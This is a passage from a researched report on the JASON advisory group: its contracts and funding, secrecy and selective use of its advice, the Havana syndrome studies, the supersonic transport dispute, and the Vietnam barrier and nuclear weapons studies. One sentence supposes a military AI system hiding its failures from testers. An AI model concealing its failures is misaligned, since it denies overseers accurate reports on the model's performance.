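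Aftergood said in WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* that JASON was "offering the opposite of cheerleading" and that the department may have decided to stop paying for such candor. This is plausible, but nobody has publicly identified a report that angered Griffin, and Physics World presented the idea as speculation. Hemley would not blame politics and pointed to JASON's "remarkable stability" under successive administrations, but he had good reason to be tactful because he was looking for new sponsors in the same government.

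There is better evidence for a wider retreat from outside advice, at least as a pattern. On March 29, 2019, the day after Hilton's letter, the Navy gave notice that it was abolishing its Naval Research Advisory Committee, which had advised it for 73 years, according to Lobner (2019). Cooper raised this at the April hearing. The Navy and Griffin's office were separate parts of the department, and no public document connects their decisions, though both may have reflected the same attitude toward outside advice.

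If the officials who spoke to Inside Defense were right, JASON nearly closed because an under secretary had lost interest in it, not because it had offended anyone. Its members had protected their right to deliver unwelcome findings, but that right did not protect the group against a loss of interest.

### Who has held and paid for the contract since 2021

The Department of Defense opened a new competition on December 23, 2020, and closed it on January 22, 2021. MITRE was the only bidder and won a contract worth up to about $47 million. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, a commercial copy of the federal record, lists a start date of February 28. Federal Compass' *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program* lists March 31, which is more likely because NNSA's contract ended on March 30.

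These databases also differ on which office is in charge. HigherGov lists research and engineering, the office that had dropped JASON, while Federal Compass lists acquisition and sustainment. The Pentagon's announcement, which Defense Daily reprinted, also names acquisition and sustainment, as Congress had directed. HigherGov's label may come from an old office code. Its record lists the funding office as "AT&L," the former acquisition and technology office that the department split into those two offices in 2018.

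In April 2021 the department placed a program management order worth $30.7 million. By July 2022 agencies had added 19 smaller orders of $30,000 to $680,000, totaling about $5.5 million. Six of the 2022 orders were for the same amount, about $205,000, and two were for exactly twice that, so JASON probably has a standard price for a study. Federal Compass doesn't show whether the members' fees come from the management order or the smaller ones. Either way, a single study at that price would pay for only a small part of a year's operations, so the Pentagon's 2019 offer could not have kept JASON going.

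By March 2026 the government had committed $46.0 million, or about $9 million a year, compared with $6.9 million a year under the earlier contract. Inflation probably accounts for most of the rise. The orders placed by then were worth $52.3 million if fully funded, well over the contract's original ceiling. GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) records that the department gave notice on March 10 that it needed to raise the ceiling.

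The Department of Defense pays for the management, and other agencies pay for the studies they order. It is harder to tell whether the department still orders studies for itself, because the public listings do not name the agency behind each order. HigherGov's description of the contract includes studies on space architecture, non-traditional sensors, pulsed power (releasing stored electricity in short, intense bursts) and plutonium aging. The plutonium work is NNSA's. The space and sensor studies could well be for the military, but an intelligence agency might have ordered them. The department probably still orders studies, and the yearly reports that Congress required should show how many.

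MITRE's contract allowed new orders until August 27, 2026, and research centers had until June 4 to express interest in the next one. The department had already placed a management order worth up to $7.0 million that runs until February 28, 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). This order outlasts the umbrella contract by six months, compared with only one month in 2019, so a late decision on the next contract would not necessarily leave JASON without anyone to run its meetings.

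## How sponsors' questions, secrecy and selective use limit the advice

Even when JASON's contract is secure, its studies can be of little use. A sponsor can ask too narrow a question, keep the answer from people who need it, or quote only the parts that support what it already wants to do. Tenure and control over their own membership protect JASON's members when they write an unwelcome report, but give them little say over what sponsors ask or how sponsors share and use the report.

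### Who decides what JASON studies

The sponsor sets out its questions in a statement of work. Members occasionally choose a subject themselves, as they did with the pandemic, but otherwise they study only what agencies ask about. If the Army asked how to make a radar more accurate, for example, it might not learn that an enemy could defeat the whole missile defense by sending more missiles.

JASON's members can widen a question somewhat once they have accepted it. In 2021 the State Department asked them what could physically have caused a set of unexplained illnesses among American diplomats. They answered, but also considered psychological explanations and warned that the government's own response might be adding to the patients' stress. They had less control over the evidence. *An Analysis of Data and Hypotheses Related to the Embassy Incidents* (2021) relied on State Department incident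 files and on combined test results from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The members could only recommend that the department analyze individual patients' records.

In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Primack and von Hippel examined how US officials had used technical advice in the controversies of the previous few years. Their chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* argues that officials usually get plenty of information from their own staff, so providing it is not the main service of high-level advisers. If so, a sponsor who asks only for more information wastes much of what outsiders could add. Another chapter, *The Advisor's Dilemma*, describes officials who wanted a report quickly and then expected its writers to forget about it. Many of these officials did not expect advisers to look seriously at anything beyond the technical issues.

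Officials sometimes don't ask for advice because they don't know whom to ask. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and a Jason, also served on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a group of 18 outside scientists who met near the White House for two days every month. In *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Garwin (2012) quoted a letter he wrote in 1969 about Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the president's national security adviser. Three of PSAC's panels were working on the war at the same time, and the committee met in Cooper's building, but he did not learn that it existed until he had left the government.

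### Unclassified but not public

Agencies can restrict who may have a report even when it is unclassified, as NNSA did with the summary of the 2026 plutonium study. JASON's 2021 report on the diplomats' illnesses is marked "Distribution F," which means that only the State Department could authorize anyone to pass it on. The stated reason was that the information was sensitive in the short term.

An outsider can request such a report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold memos and letters within or between agencies that they would not have to hand over in a lawsuit. Agencies often use it to protect their deliberations. To qualify for this protection, a document must be written before the agency adopts a policy and must contain opinions, recommendations or deliberations about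 a legal or policy matter.

In August 2018 Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) requested a 2016 JASON report, *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) found the 133-page report and seven months later refused to release any of it. USDA (2019) said that disclosure could inhibit frank exchange among its staff and confuse the public about its policies. It also said it could treat the report as internal because agencies may treat advice they request from outside consultants that way. Aftergood reported that the document was unclassified and that the refusal was under appeal.

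The argument that confidentiality protects frank advice is weak in this case. JASON's members are not agency staff, and tenured professors with a reputation for bluntness are unlikely to soften their views on crop measurement because the public might read them. Because the report covered techniques, much of it was probably description, which the department could have released without the recommendations.

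The refusal also puts JASON in an odd legal position. The Federal Advisory Committee Act probably does not cover it because officials do not control it, yet the Department of Agriculture could treat its report as internal correspondence. Both readings have some legal support, but together they let an agency take outside advice without an open meeting or a public report.

Outsiders must also know that a report exists before they can ask for it. One year FAS obtained the program of JASON's closed fall meeting and learned that the group had completed at least seven studies, including "Solar EMP" and "Domestic Nuclear Surge Operations." FAS then had to request a review of the studies for public release.

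An agency's delay can have much the same effect as a refusal. In *Science*, von Hippel and Primack (1972) described how a government contractor found in 1966 that the weed killer 2,4,5-T caused birth defects. For three and a half years, officials kept sending the report back for further study while the US military used enormous quantities of the chemical in Vietnam. When a manufacturer then suggested that an impurity was to blame, scientists repeated the experiments in about six weeks and found that both the impurity and the weed killer caused birth defects.

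### The Havana syndrome studies

Starting in late 2016, American intelligence officers and diplomats in Havana reported strange noises or pressure in the head, followed by vertigo, pain and trouble concentrating. Many suspected an attack with sound or microwaves. The State Department gave JASON eight recordings that staff had linked to their injuries and asked for a quick study of what made the noise.

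JASON finished the study in November 2018. The members focused on two cellphone videos from one patient and compared the sound with recordings of insects, according to BuzzFeed News, which obtained the report through a freedom-of-information request. They concluded with high confidence that the sound came from the Indies short-tailed cricket, which is very loud. They also suggested, with low confidence, that it could have come from a concrete-vibrating machine with worn bearings. They considered microwaves or ultrasound highly unlikely sources, partly because the Wi-Fi and other electronics in the house had kept working.

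The cricket was a better explanation for the noise than for the illness. The Nation's *The Secrets of the So-Called "Havana Syndrome"* pointed out that seven of the eight recordings did not coincide with the start of anyone's symptoms, and that some patients had heard nothing. James Lin, a biomedical engineer who favored the microwave theory, told BuzzFeed that an ordinary recorder cannot pick up the "sound" that microwave pulses can produce inside a person's head. On that view, the recordings were unrelated to the real cases. JASON thought psychological effects might explain important parts of the injuries, but could not rule out that an adversary had played the noises to disguise some other attack.

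The State Department classified JASON's report as secret and did not show it to the National Academies of Sciences panel that the department had asked to investigate the illnesses. In 2020 the panel named pulsed radio energy, which includes microwaves, as the most plausible cause. It might have reached the same conclusion after reading the report, but it would have had to address JASON's calculations first.

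When the report came out in 2021, censors had blacked out about 80 percent of its 98 pages, reportedly to protect intelligence officers among the patients. BuzzFeed read it as dismissing microwaves as the cause of the illnesses. The Nation disagreed, and its reading is more careful. JASON had written that no single energy source could produce both the recorded noises and the medical effects, which leaves open the possibility that microwaves injured people without making the noises. But the recommendations about electromagnetic threats are blacked out, so readers can't tell how seriously the members took that possibility.

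Officials gave inconsistent accounts of how the government used the study. A State Department spokesperson told BuzzFeed that JASON had "assisted us in our ongoing investigation," but would not explain why the department had kept the report from the National Academies. A senior Biden administration official said the report did not match the administration's understanding of the illnesses and "has not informed our response."

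By then JASON was finishing its second study, which covered about 200 reported cases around the world. The members found ordinary explanations for all but 20 to 30, and no compelling evidence of traumatic brain injury in the medical data. They ruled out sound beamed from a distance, ionizing radiation, and radio energy below 500 megahertz or above 30 gigahertz. They considered short radio pulses between those frequencies a possible but unlikely cause of some cases, because no well-established mechanism would let the pulses do lasting damage without the victim's skin feeling hot. The members could not conclude that anyone had attacked the diplomats, but they did not exclude deliberate harassment. They recommended a standard questionnaire for new incidents and radio sensors at selected sites.

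They also recommended open communication with staff to reduce fear, but staff could see the report only if the department allowed it. The report began circulating early in 2022, according to KEYT, a California television station. JASON corrected minor errors that February, and the department released a redacted copy of the corrected version. The original also had two classified appendices.

Officials made more use of this study than of the first. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* cited JASON's reading of the NIH data as one reason to think the medical evidence pointed away from a foreign adversary. That was reasonable, although JASON had warned that the NIH study was unfinished and might reach a different conclusion.

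By then, however, another panel had disagreed. Microwave News reported that a government panel whose members all had top secret clearances supported the National Academies' finding about pulsed radio energy in September 2022. The experts had disagreed despite their clearances, so officials could now cite cleared experts in support of either theory.

### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Selective use is easiest to document when the withheld report later becomes public, as one did in the dispute over the supersonic transport, a passenger plane designed to fly faster than sound. President Kennedy committed the government to developing the plane in 1963. By 1969 Boeing's design had grown to more than twice the planned maximum weight. It was expected to be very noisy at airports and to produce a loud boom along the whole supersonic part of its route.

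President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office that year, one by a committee of government officials and the other by a panel of outside experts under Garwin. Both were unfavorable, according to Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Supersonic Transport*, and Garwin's panel recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon decided in September to go ahead with the project.

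The administration tried to keep both reviews private. Henry Reuss, a Wisconsin congressman, eventually obtained the officials' papers, but not the Garwin report. In an April 1970 letter, reproduced in part in *Advice and Dissent*, the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the Garwin report was "highly critical" of the program, even though it recommended canceling the contracts. The program's director, William Magruder, also assured Congress that the government's scientific advisers had found no likelihood of significant environmental harm, although the officials had written in their review that a very high percentage of people exposed to the sonic boom would find it intolerable.

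Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. Garwin did not disclose its contents. Speaking for himself and using public sources, he described how the aviation agency had relaxed its requirements each time Boeing failed to meet them. He also compared the supersonic plane's expected airport noise, 125 decibels on a scale adjusted for human hearing, with the 108 allowed for a new jumbo jet. That 17-decibel difference is about 50 times the sound power, so one supersonic plane would be as noisy as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

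The Senate voted against funding the program in December 1970, and Congress ended it about four months later. An appeals court ruled on April 13, 1971, that the Garwin report was subject to the Freedom of Information Act and told the lower court to consider whether any exemption protected it, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971). The government released the report while the case was still open, but after the votes it would have informed.

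Garwin's testimony helped but did not decide the matter alone. William Shurcliff, a physicist who led a citizens' campaign against the sonic boom, had no inside information and was perhaps the more effective critic. Congress was also worried about the cost.

Officials treated advice on missile defense similarly. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a limited system aimed at Chinese missiles, and cited seven senior scientists who had opposed a larger system against Soviet missiles. He left out that six of them had also opposed the limited system. Later John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, told Congress that an expert committee had found the equipment for a revised system fit for its purpose. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, replied that it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it.

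During the Vietnam War, the military adopted a proposal by JASON's members for an electronic barrier but continued the bombing it was meant to replace. One leader of that study, who told Primack and von Hippel "I was a dupe," gave up all his government advisory posts.

Nixon abolished PSAC in early 1973. Garwin thought that the committee's conflict with supporters of missile defense had probably contributed and that White House staff were unhappy about members' testimony to Congress. To avoid conflict with the White House, members had asked DuBridge before testifying on missile defense whether they should resign. He consulted Nixon and told them to stay. The thesis *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* also links the end of the advisory system to public dissent by leading scientists.

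Private advice had caused trouble too. Every year a PSAC panel sent the president a Top Secret report explaining how an enemy could defeat the Army's latest missile defense. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo from an aide, "We must get PSAC out of strategy." Garwin presented the note as a response to those reports. If Garwin was right, keeping quiet in public might not have saved the committee.

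### What a confidential adviser owes the public

Garwin told critics that he felt "like a lawyer who has many clients." He thought that advising the president did not stop him from advising Congress, as long as he kept each client's confidential information from the other. Defenders of secrecy used the same comparison to argue the opposite, because a lawyer keeps a client's business private.

Primack and von Hippel objected that a lawyer's client has an opponent, which in this case would have to be Congress and the public. They proposed that advisers had a duty to tell the public about government policies that might threaten its health and welfare, and to speak up when officials distorted a public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. In their view, an election every four years did not relieve an adviser of the ordinary responsibilities of a citizen.

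Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, said in a 1971 discussion printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that a full-time member of an administration who wanted to fight its policies should resign. He thought a part-time adviser owed the administration much less, although colleagues still considered public disagreement bad taste and had criticized Garwin for it. Wiesner had also come to believe that secrecy had harmed the country more than complete openness would have. He thought skeptics could have exposed the exaggerated estimates of Soviet bombers in the 1950s if intelligence officials had had to show their evidence.

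A stronger argument for confidentiality than the comparison with lawyers is that officials may stop sharing information with advisers who are likely to testify against them, and may replace those advisers with people who agree with everything. Primack and von Hippel accepted that this was a legitimate worry, but replied that advisers tend to overestimate their future influence and can put off using it until nobody is interested. They also argued that advisers have less influence inside government when Congress and the public know too little to hold officials to account.

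Private advice has sometimes persuaded people who would not listen in public. As a candidate in 1960, Kennedy attacked President Eisenhower for failing to deploy a missile defense. After the election, his science advisers quickly persuaded him that the technology was not ready, and he refused to deploy it. The reversal would probably have been harder if the same scientists had been criticizing him in the newspapers. Some advice also has to be secret. A secret panel in the 1950s proposed the U-2 spy plane and the first photographic satellites, which it could hardly have discussed openly without warning the Soviet Union.

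Primack and von Hippel found that in every controversy they studied, public activity by scientists influenced the outcome more than confidential advice did. But they chose issues that had already become national debates, which left out matters that confidential advice had settled quietly. Their cases therefore probably make confidential advice look less effective than it was.

Mervis wrote in *Mr. President, What About...?* that advice has to be confidential to be useful, but advisers get their authority from the public's trust in their expertise. An official who cites unnamed experts relies on that trust, even though people can't check whether the experts agreed.

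Garwin could serve both sides because the important facts about the supersonic transport were public. A Jason who learned from classified tests that a military AI system had been hiding its failures would have much less public evidence to cite. That adviser could legally press the point inside the government, try to reach members of Congress who were allowed to hear it, or resign without saying why.

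Drell's reply to Foster suggests that advisers could accept a smaller duty, even on secret subjects, to correct officials who misstate their advice. He didn't need to publish the committee's report to say that it had made no such recommendation. Officials who expect to be corrected have a reason to quote their advisers accurately, and the advice can stay private.

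## The Vietnam War studies and the protests against JASON members

JASON's two best-known studies of the Vietnam War both began in the summer of 1966. In one, members designed a barrier of sensors, mines and aircraft to stop North Vietnam from sending soldiers and supplies to the South. In the other, four members argued that the United States had little to gain from using nuclear weapons in the war and a great deal to lose. The barrier made JASON notorious. The nuclear study might have helped its reputation, but the title, which sounded like a proposal, became public while the Pentagon kept the text secret for 35 years.

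JASON's members largely chose this work themselves. Seymour Deitchman, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses who worked with JASON that summer, wrote in *An Insider's Account* that the apparently endless bombing of North Vietnam troubled them and that they hoped to help the United States find a way out. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and former presidential science adviser, helped them ask Defense Secretary Robert McNamara whether he would welcome a study, and McNamara said yes.

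They also examined whether the bombing, and the wider strategy of wearing the enemy down, was working, and concluded that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to fight in the South. Deitchman added a short paper arguing that the United States could not win by attrition, because the enemy started most of the fighting and could keep its losses in line with its recruitment. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary who helped shape the war strategy, was unhappy with the briefing. By Deitchman's account, he complained that the members had failed to prove the strategy was a winning one, and did not take the briefing as a reason to rethink it.

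### How the barrier would have worked

Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966), in *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, first tried to establish what the barrier had to stop. North Vietnam sent supplies through Laos mostly by truck, at night, at 5 to 10 miles an hour. Its soldiers walked, mainly along two trails. On other points, the officials who briefed the group contradicted one another, even about whether the trucks drove with their lights on. For planning, the group assumed 7,000 soldiers a month and 180 tons of trucked supplies a day.

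The part aimed at soldiers would have covered a strip of mountains about 100 kilometers long and 20 deep, running west from the border zone between the two Vietnams into Laos. Aircraft would scatter small mines called Gravel over the unused valleys and slopes to prevent anyone from opening a new trail. The group assumed that soldiers could clear Gravel from the two trails already in use, so the system would detect them there by sound. Aircraft would drop charges the size of an aspirin on the trails, which would bang loudly underfoot without injuring anyone wearing shoes. Microphones adapted from the Navy's submarine-listening buoys would hang from parachutes in the treetops, pick up the bang from about 200 feet away and report it by radio.

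Patrol planes would stay overhead day and night to receive the signals. When the bangs formed a pattern, a crew would drop more Gravel to pin the marching group down and call in attack aircraft with cluster bombs. Each bomb would scatter about 600 bomblets over a circle some 800 feet across, because the pilots would know only roughly where the soldiers were. Trucks were easier to find, since the microphones could pick up an engine from 2,000 feet. If each truck carried two tons and each convoy had ten trucks, moving 180 tons a day would take nine convoys, which would require nine strikes.

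Every month the system would use about 20 million Gravel mines, 25 million of the noisemaking charges, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 microphones. Deitchman and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $800 million a year to run, mostly for mines and cluster bombs, not counting new factories or lost aircraft.

The group acknowledged that North Vietnam could counter the barrier by sweeping the mines, making porters walk ahead of the soldiers, setting off sensors to lure aircraft into antiaircraft fire, or going around by sea or through Cambodia. Deitchman and colleagues thought countermeasures would probably appear within a few months, so the barrier was worth installing only as the first stage of a system that engineers kept improving. Deitchman recalled that they gave McNamara odds of about one in twenty.

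They were less careful about how willing the opponent was to take losses. The design aimed for a 30 percent chance of killing the moving targets it detected, because they presumed that North Vietnam would not keep sending people at that rate of loss. They offered no evidence for this, and it fits badly with their own description of the other side as "highly determined and ingenious human beings."

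They also gave little thought to the people who lived there. They estimated that the region had about 20 or fewer people per square mile, with many villages deserted, and called the strip for the foot barrier essentially unpopulated. A density of 20 would still mean about 15,000 people in the strip. The report contains no estimate of how many of them the mines would injure.

Members later defended the barrier as a substitute for bombing the North. That seems to have been the hope, but the design depended on heavy bombing in Laos. Deitchman and colleagues also wrote that the barrier "would most likely be added to" existing efforts against infiltration. They may have been thinking mainly of the air strikes already under way in Laos, so the sentence does not show what they expected for the North. But they did not make an end to the bombing a condition of building the barrier.

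### Whether the barrier was JASON's work

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a longtime JASON member, said in a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, "This main barrier project wasn't ours." He said the barrier came from a separate, higher-level group in Massachusetts that called itself JASON East and shared only its administration with JASON.

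The study's title page is strong evidence against him. It names the institute's JASON Division and lists 15 contributors, including JASON's first chairman, Murph Goldberger, and his successor, Harold Lewis. Four other contributors, including Murray Gell-Mann, later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Deitchman, who was on the institute's staff and was not a Jason, recalled working out the basic scheme in one afternoon with five Jasons.

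Dyson was right that there was a second group. Deitchman and colleagues mention one that worked in parallel on a guarded, mined fence along the border and did not get far enough to write a final report. Senior scientists from the Boston area, including Kistiakowsky, also helped present the work to McNamara. The two efforts would have been easy to confuse decades later, especially since JASON held its own planning meeting at a girls' school in Massachusetts before moving to Santa Barbara, California, for the main session. But JASON members, not the second group, designed the system of sensors, mines and cluster bombs that the protesters objected to.

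### What the Pentagon built

McNamara liked the idea because it was new and the bombing was not producing results. When the scientists came to brief him around the start of September, he told them he had already read the report, opened it at pages he had marked and asked mostly about the barrier. On September 15, 1966, he ordered work to begin without waiting for the final judgment of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, several of whom opposed it.

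The plan combined a line of fortified posts near the coast with the air-supported system farther west. The Pentagon budgeted $1.5 billion to build it and $740 million a year to run it. The annual figure equals the sum of JASON's costs for the two halves of its design, $340 million for the foot trails and $400 million for the roads, so officials seem to have taken it straight from the study. Marines bulldozed a strip 600 meters wide and 11 kilometers long for the fortified line but stopped building in October 1968. The Air Force kept the sensor system in Laos going under the name Igloo White.

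The barrier's results were mixed at best. The sensors were good at finding trucks, but the military never deployed the planned matching system on the foot trails, and many of the special munitions did not work. Some sensors went instead to Khe Sanh, a Marine base that North Vietnamese forces besieged in early 1968. Deitchman thought they were very important in ending the siege, because the base's artillery officer had visited JASON in Santa Barbara and knew how to use them. Deitchman was not a neutral judge, since he had helped bring the barrier to Vietnam. Locating troops around a fixed base was also much easier than sealing off a mountain range. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the barrier had not met its goals despite its high cost. The Pentagon's official historians later left open how much infiltration it had stopped.

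McNamara had accepted the barrier, but the administration had not acted on the finding that led the members to propose it, and the bombing of the North continued until November 1968. In Laos, the military used the sensors to find more targets to bomb.

### The case against nuclear weapons in Vietnam

According to Dyson's *What is JASON?* (2003), the nuclear study began with a remark at a party in the spring of 1966. A senior officer whom President Johnson listened to suggested that the United States could "toss in a nuke" now and then to keep its enemies guessing. In the 1998 interview, Dyson had identified the officer as Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Dyson could not tell whether Taylor was joking. Deitchman had often heard military planners say that a few nuclear weapons would close the Mu Gia Pass, on the main supply route into Laos, so others were probably taking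 the idea seriously.

Dyson wrote *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967) with the chemist Robert Gomer and the physicists Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright. The four spent a combined three months on it. The study covers only tactical use, meaning attacks on military targets in the area of the fighting. They wanted to stick to technical analysis and avoid "political and moral judgments."

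Their main objection was that American forces could rarely find anything worth hitting. In an Army exercise, observers in a fast reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over some 350 targets, such as infantry companies and missile sites, and found none of them. Observers in a slower plane found 31 percent of 72 targets. They conceded that bridges, airfields and missile sites made good nuclear targets, and that nuclear weapons could devastate troops who moved in large masses, but the North Vietnamese moved in small groups under trees.

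Nuclear explosions could also block a trail by knocking down the forest across it, but "a tree can only be blown down once." By the study's guess, one person could clear about ten feet of trail a day, so 50,000 people could reopen a substantial part of the network in a month or two. The fallen trunks would then shelter them from the next explosion.

Radioactive fallout looked like a more lasting barrier, so they calculated how much would be needed. Suppose that explosions spread Y megatons' worth of fission products evenly along a front L miles long. Someone who crosses on foot two weeks later, at three miles an hour, receives about 800 × Y/L rem, a unit of radiation dose. The depth of the contaminated strip makes no difference, because spreading the same fallout over a deeper strip thins it but also lengthens the walk through it. They judged that a soldier could accept 40 rem. To reach even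 that dose, the United States would have to explode one megaton for every 20 miles of front and repeat it every two weeks, which comes to 130 megatons a year for 100 miles. People living 200 miles away would then receive about 30 rem in every two-week period when the wind blew toward them, or around 400 rem in a year. Fallout heavy enough to stop soldiers from crossing would therefore kill civilians living far from the barrier, because they would be exposed for much longer.

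They also estimated how many nuclear weapons it would take to replace the conventional bombing of the North's supply lines. American aircraft had flown roughly 28,600 attack sorties in a year, and analysts at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, had equated one nuclear weapon with about 12 sorties. After allowing for a 37-day pause in the bombing that year, they arrived at about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. Even under that bombardment, the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, could still have brought in supplies by bicycle.

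RAND's war games had made nuclear weapons look far more effective. In one, 208 weapons killed 140,000 invading troops in 30 days, nearly 700 per weapon. Dyson and colleagues objected that the players had marched 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days, which no sensible commander would do against a nuclear opponent. In another organization's games, where players let the enemy react intelligently, each strike on troops in open, large-scale battle caused about 100 casualties. Dyson and colleagues thought the RAND figures were probably ten times too high.

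The second half of the argument was that American forces made much better targets than their enemies. They were concentrated at 14 bases, with about 70 target areas full of troops, vehicles or supplies. If the Soviet Union gave guerrillas about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, each somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and they fired them all in a coordinated attack, the attack would essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" considered a series of separate attacks more likely. Even single explosions at three bases might kill 5,000 Americans, about as many as were then dying in the war each year. The paper added that a nuclear precedent would encourage guerrillas elsewhere, and named the locks of the Panama Canal as an easy target.

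This half depends on a weapon the authors did not know existed. The smallest Soviet tactical warheads then known weighed around 1,000 pounds, too heavy for guerrillas to handle easily. The authors reasoned that the Soviet Union could build lighter ones, since the United States already had, and that porters could bring 50 to 100 of them down the trails in several months. Their argument was reasonable as a warning, but less certain than the calculations about trees and fallout. Dyson's later summary, that the United States would have lost within a couple of weeks, went well beyond the report.

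### Weinberg's admission

After the Pentagon released the study, Weinberg wrote in *What is JASON?* that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning." He had ethical objections to using nuclear weapons and would not have helped write the report if he had expected it to reach the opposite conclusion. He and his coauthors left those objections out because including them would have cast doubt on the impartiality of the analysis. Weinberg also assumed that officials would consider themselves just as capable of ethical judgment as a group of physicists.

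Expecting a result is normal in science, and a reader with the right clearance could check the work. The study includes the fallout calculation and its assumptions, and the authors conceded points to the other side. The more serious problem is that Weinberg would have stayed away from a study he expected to favor nuclear weapons. If enough members choose their work that way, officials will receive careful studies on only one side, however honest each study is. This is a kind of selective use by the advisers, and it would be harder for officials to detect than a sponsor's selective quotation is for the public.

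JASON's authority was technical, so leaving ethics out of the analysis was defensible, but concealing that the authors had an ethical stake was harder to justify. They could have said in a sentence that they opposed nuclear use on ethical grounds and were setting those grounds aside. Some officers might then have dismissed the report, but they would have had a fair chance to check it for bias.

### Whether the nuclear study changed anything

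Deitchman returned to the Pentagon in the autumn of 1966 and heard no more talk of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He inferred that McNamara had seen the results and ended it. POGO later cited his recollection as a sign of JASON's value. Gordon MacDonald, who had contributed to the barrier study and was an executive at the institute, said in 1998 that the report had strongly affected Johnson and McNamara.

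The evidence that the study had little effect is better. Deitchman himself could not remember the subject coming up when the scientists met McNamara. Harold Brown, who ran Pentagon research until about that time, recalled no briefing on it, and Lewis, JASON's chairman, told the Nautilus Institute that the study had been no big deal. Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned of any effect. Nor had talk of using nuclear weapons ended for good. In February 1968, with Khe Sanh under siege, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked the Pacific commander to look at nuclear options.

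The study also began from a view that most people in the field already held, that nuclear weapons would not bring a military advantage worth the political damage. It described this view as widely shared by military experts and the public, and aimed to test the intuition with detailed analysis. Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* presented the report as the conclusion of the US government, but no agency had adopted it. At most, the study probably gave better arguments to officials who already opposed using nuclear weapons.

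### The protests

Outsiders could do little about this until 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war that described the barrier study. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this was the first unwelcome publicity JASON had received. In the spring of 1972, the administration stepped up the bombing again.

On April 24, 1972, protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several Jasons taught. The protesters included students, professors from 20 colleges and universities around New York, and members of Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, a left-wing group. Its magazine, Science for the People, covered the campaign in *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972), which also argued that a university had no excuse for keeping secret documents if its research was as harmless as it claimed.

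That summer, protesters in Europe disrupted lectures by visiting Jasons. *Science for the People* ran a report on this titled "European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation," which appears in the Marxists Internet Archive's contents list for the magazine. Dyson recalled that Sidney Drell and Gell-Mann were physically harassed. Someone burned down MacDonald's garage, and Richard Garwin was called a baby killer.

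Secrecy made it harder for members to defend themselves. The titles of JASON's reports were not secret, so colleagues in France and Italy could read that Dyson had written about using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, but he could not tell them that he had argued against it. Weinberg had the same difficulty. The Pentagon took 19 years to answer the Nautilus Institute's request for the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, and released it in December 2002 with some passages removed.

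The protesters set out their case most fully in *Science Against The People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a December 1972 pamphlet co-written by the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz. It has separate chapters on JASON's history, its people, their reasons for taking part and their accountability. The introduction, which Science for the People has republished, objects to the way JASON joined military strategy to the prestige of academic science. JASON's forty or so members included some of the country's best-known physicists, who worked publicly as professors while quietly helping the Pentagon with work they were "not free to answer" for.

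This complaint was stronger than the slogans made it sound. JASON was meant to bring outside criticism to secret work, but its own secret designs were just as hard for outsiders to criticize. If a design contained a bad assumption about how people would respond to cluster bombs, officials would still be more likely to trust it because of the designer's reputation as a physicist, even though skill in physics was no evidence of good judgment on that question.

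### Who was responsible

Dyson answered that he had done nothing wrong and would not behave as though he had. He thought resigning would only have strengthened the protesters' case. He had worked for the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command during the Second World War, and concluded from it that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. The astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter drew the opposite conclusion and left JASON. He objected less to the barrier than to any association with a government that was doing such bad things. In the Web of Stories recording, Dyson confirmed the interviewer's suggestion that Francis Low and Weinberg also resigned.

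The barrier's designers could say that they had been trying to end the bombing. At least one leader of that work came to regret it. He called himself a dupe and gave up his advisory posts. Other members stayed, and some turned toward energy and climate in the following years.

According to Weinberg, JASON's members had never agreed about the war. Some saw it as a military problem they could help with, others saw it as a nasty business best ended by winning, and others, including him, wanted nothing to do with it. It was unfair to hold them all equally responsible for the barrier. The barrier study's title page lists Gell-Mann but not Drell, Garwin or Dyson. Those three may have contributed to later work on the barrier, but protesters in 1972 could not check even the title page, because the Pentagon did not approve the study for unlimited public release until 1993.

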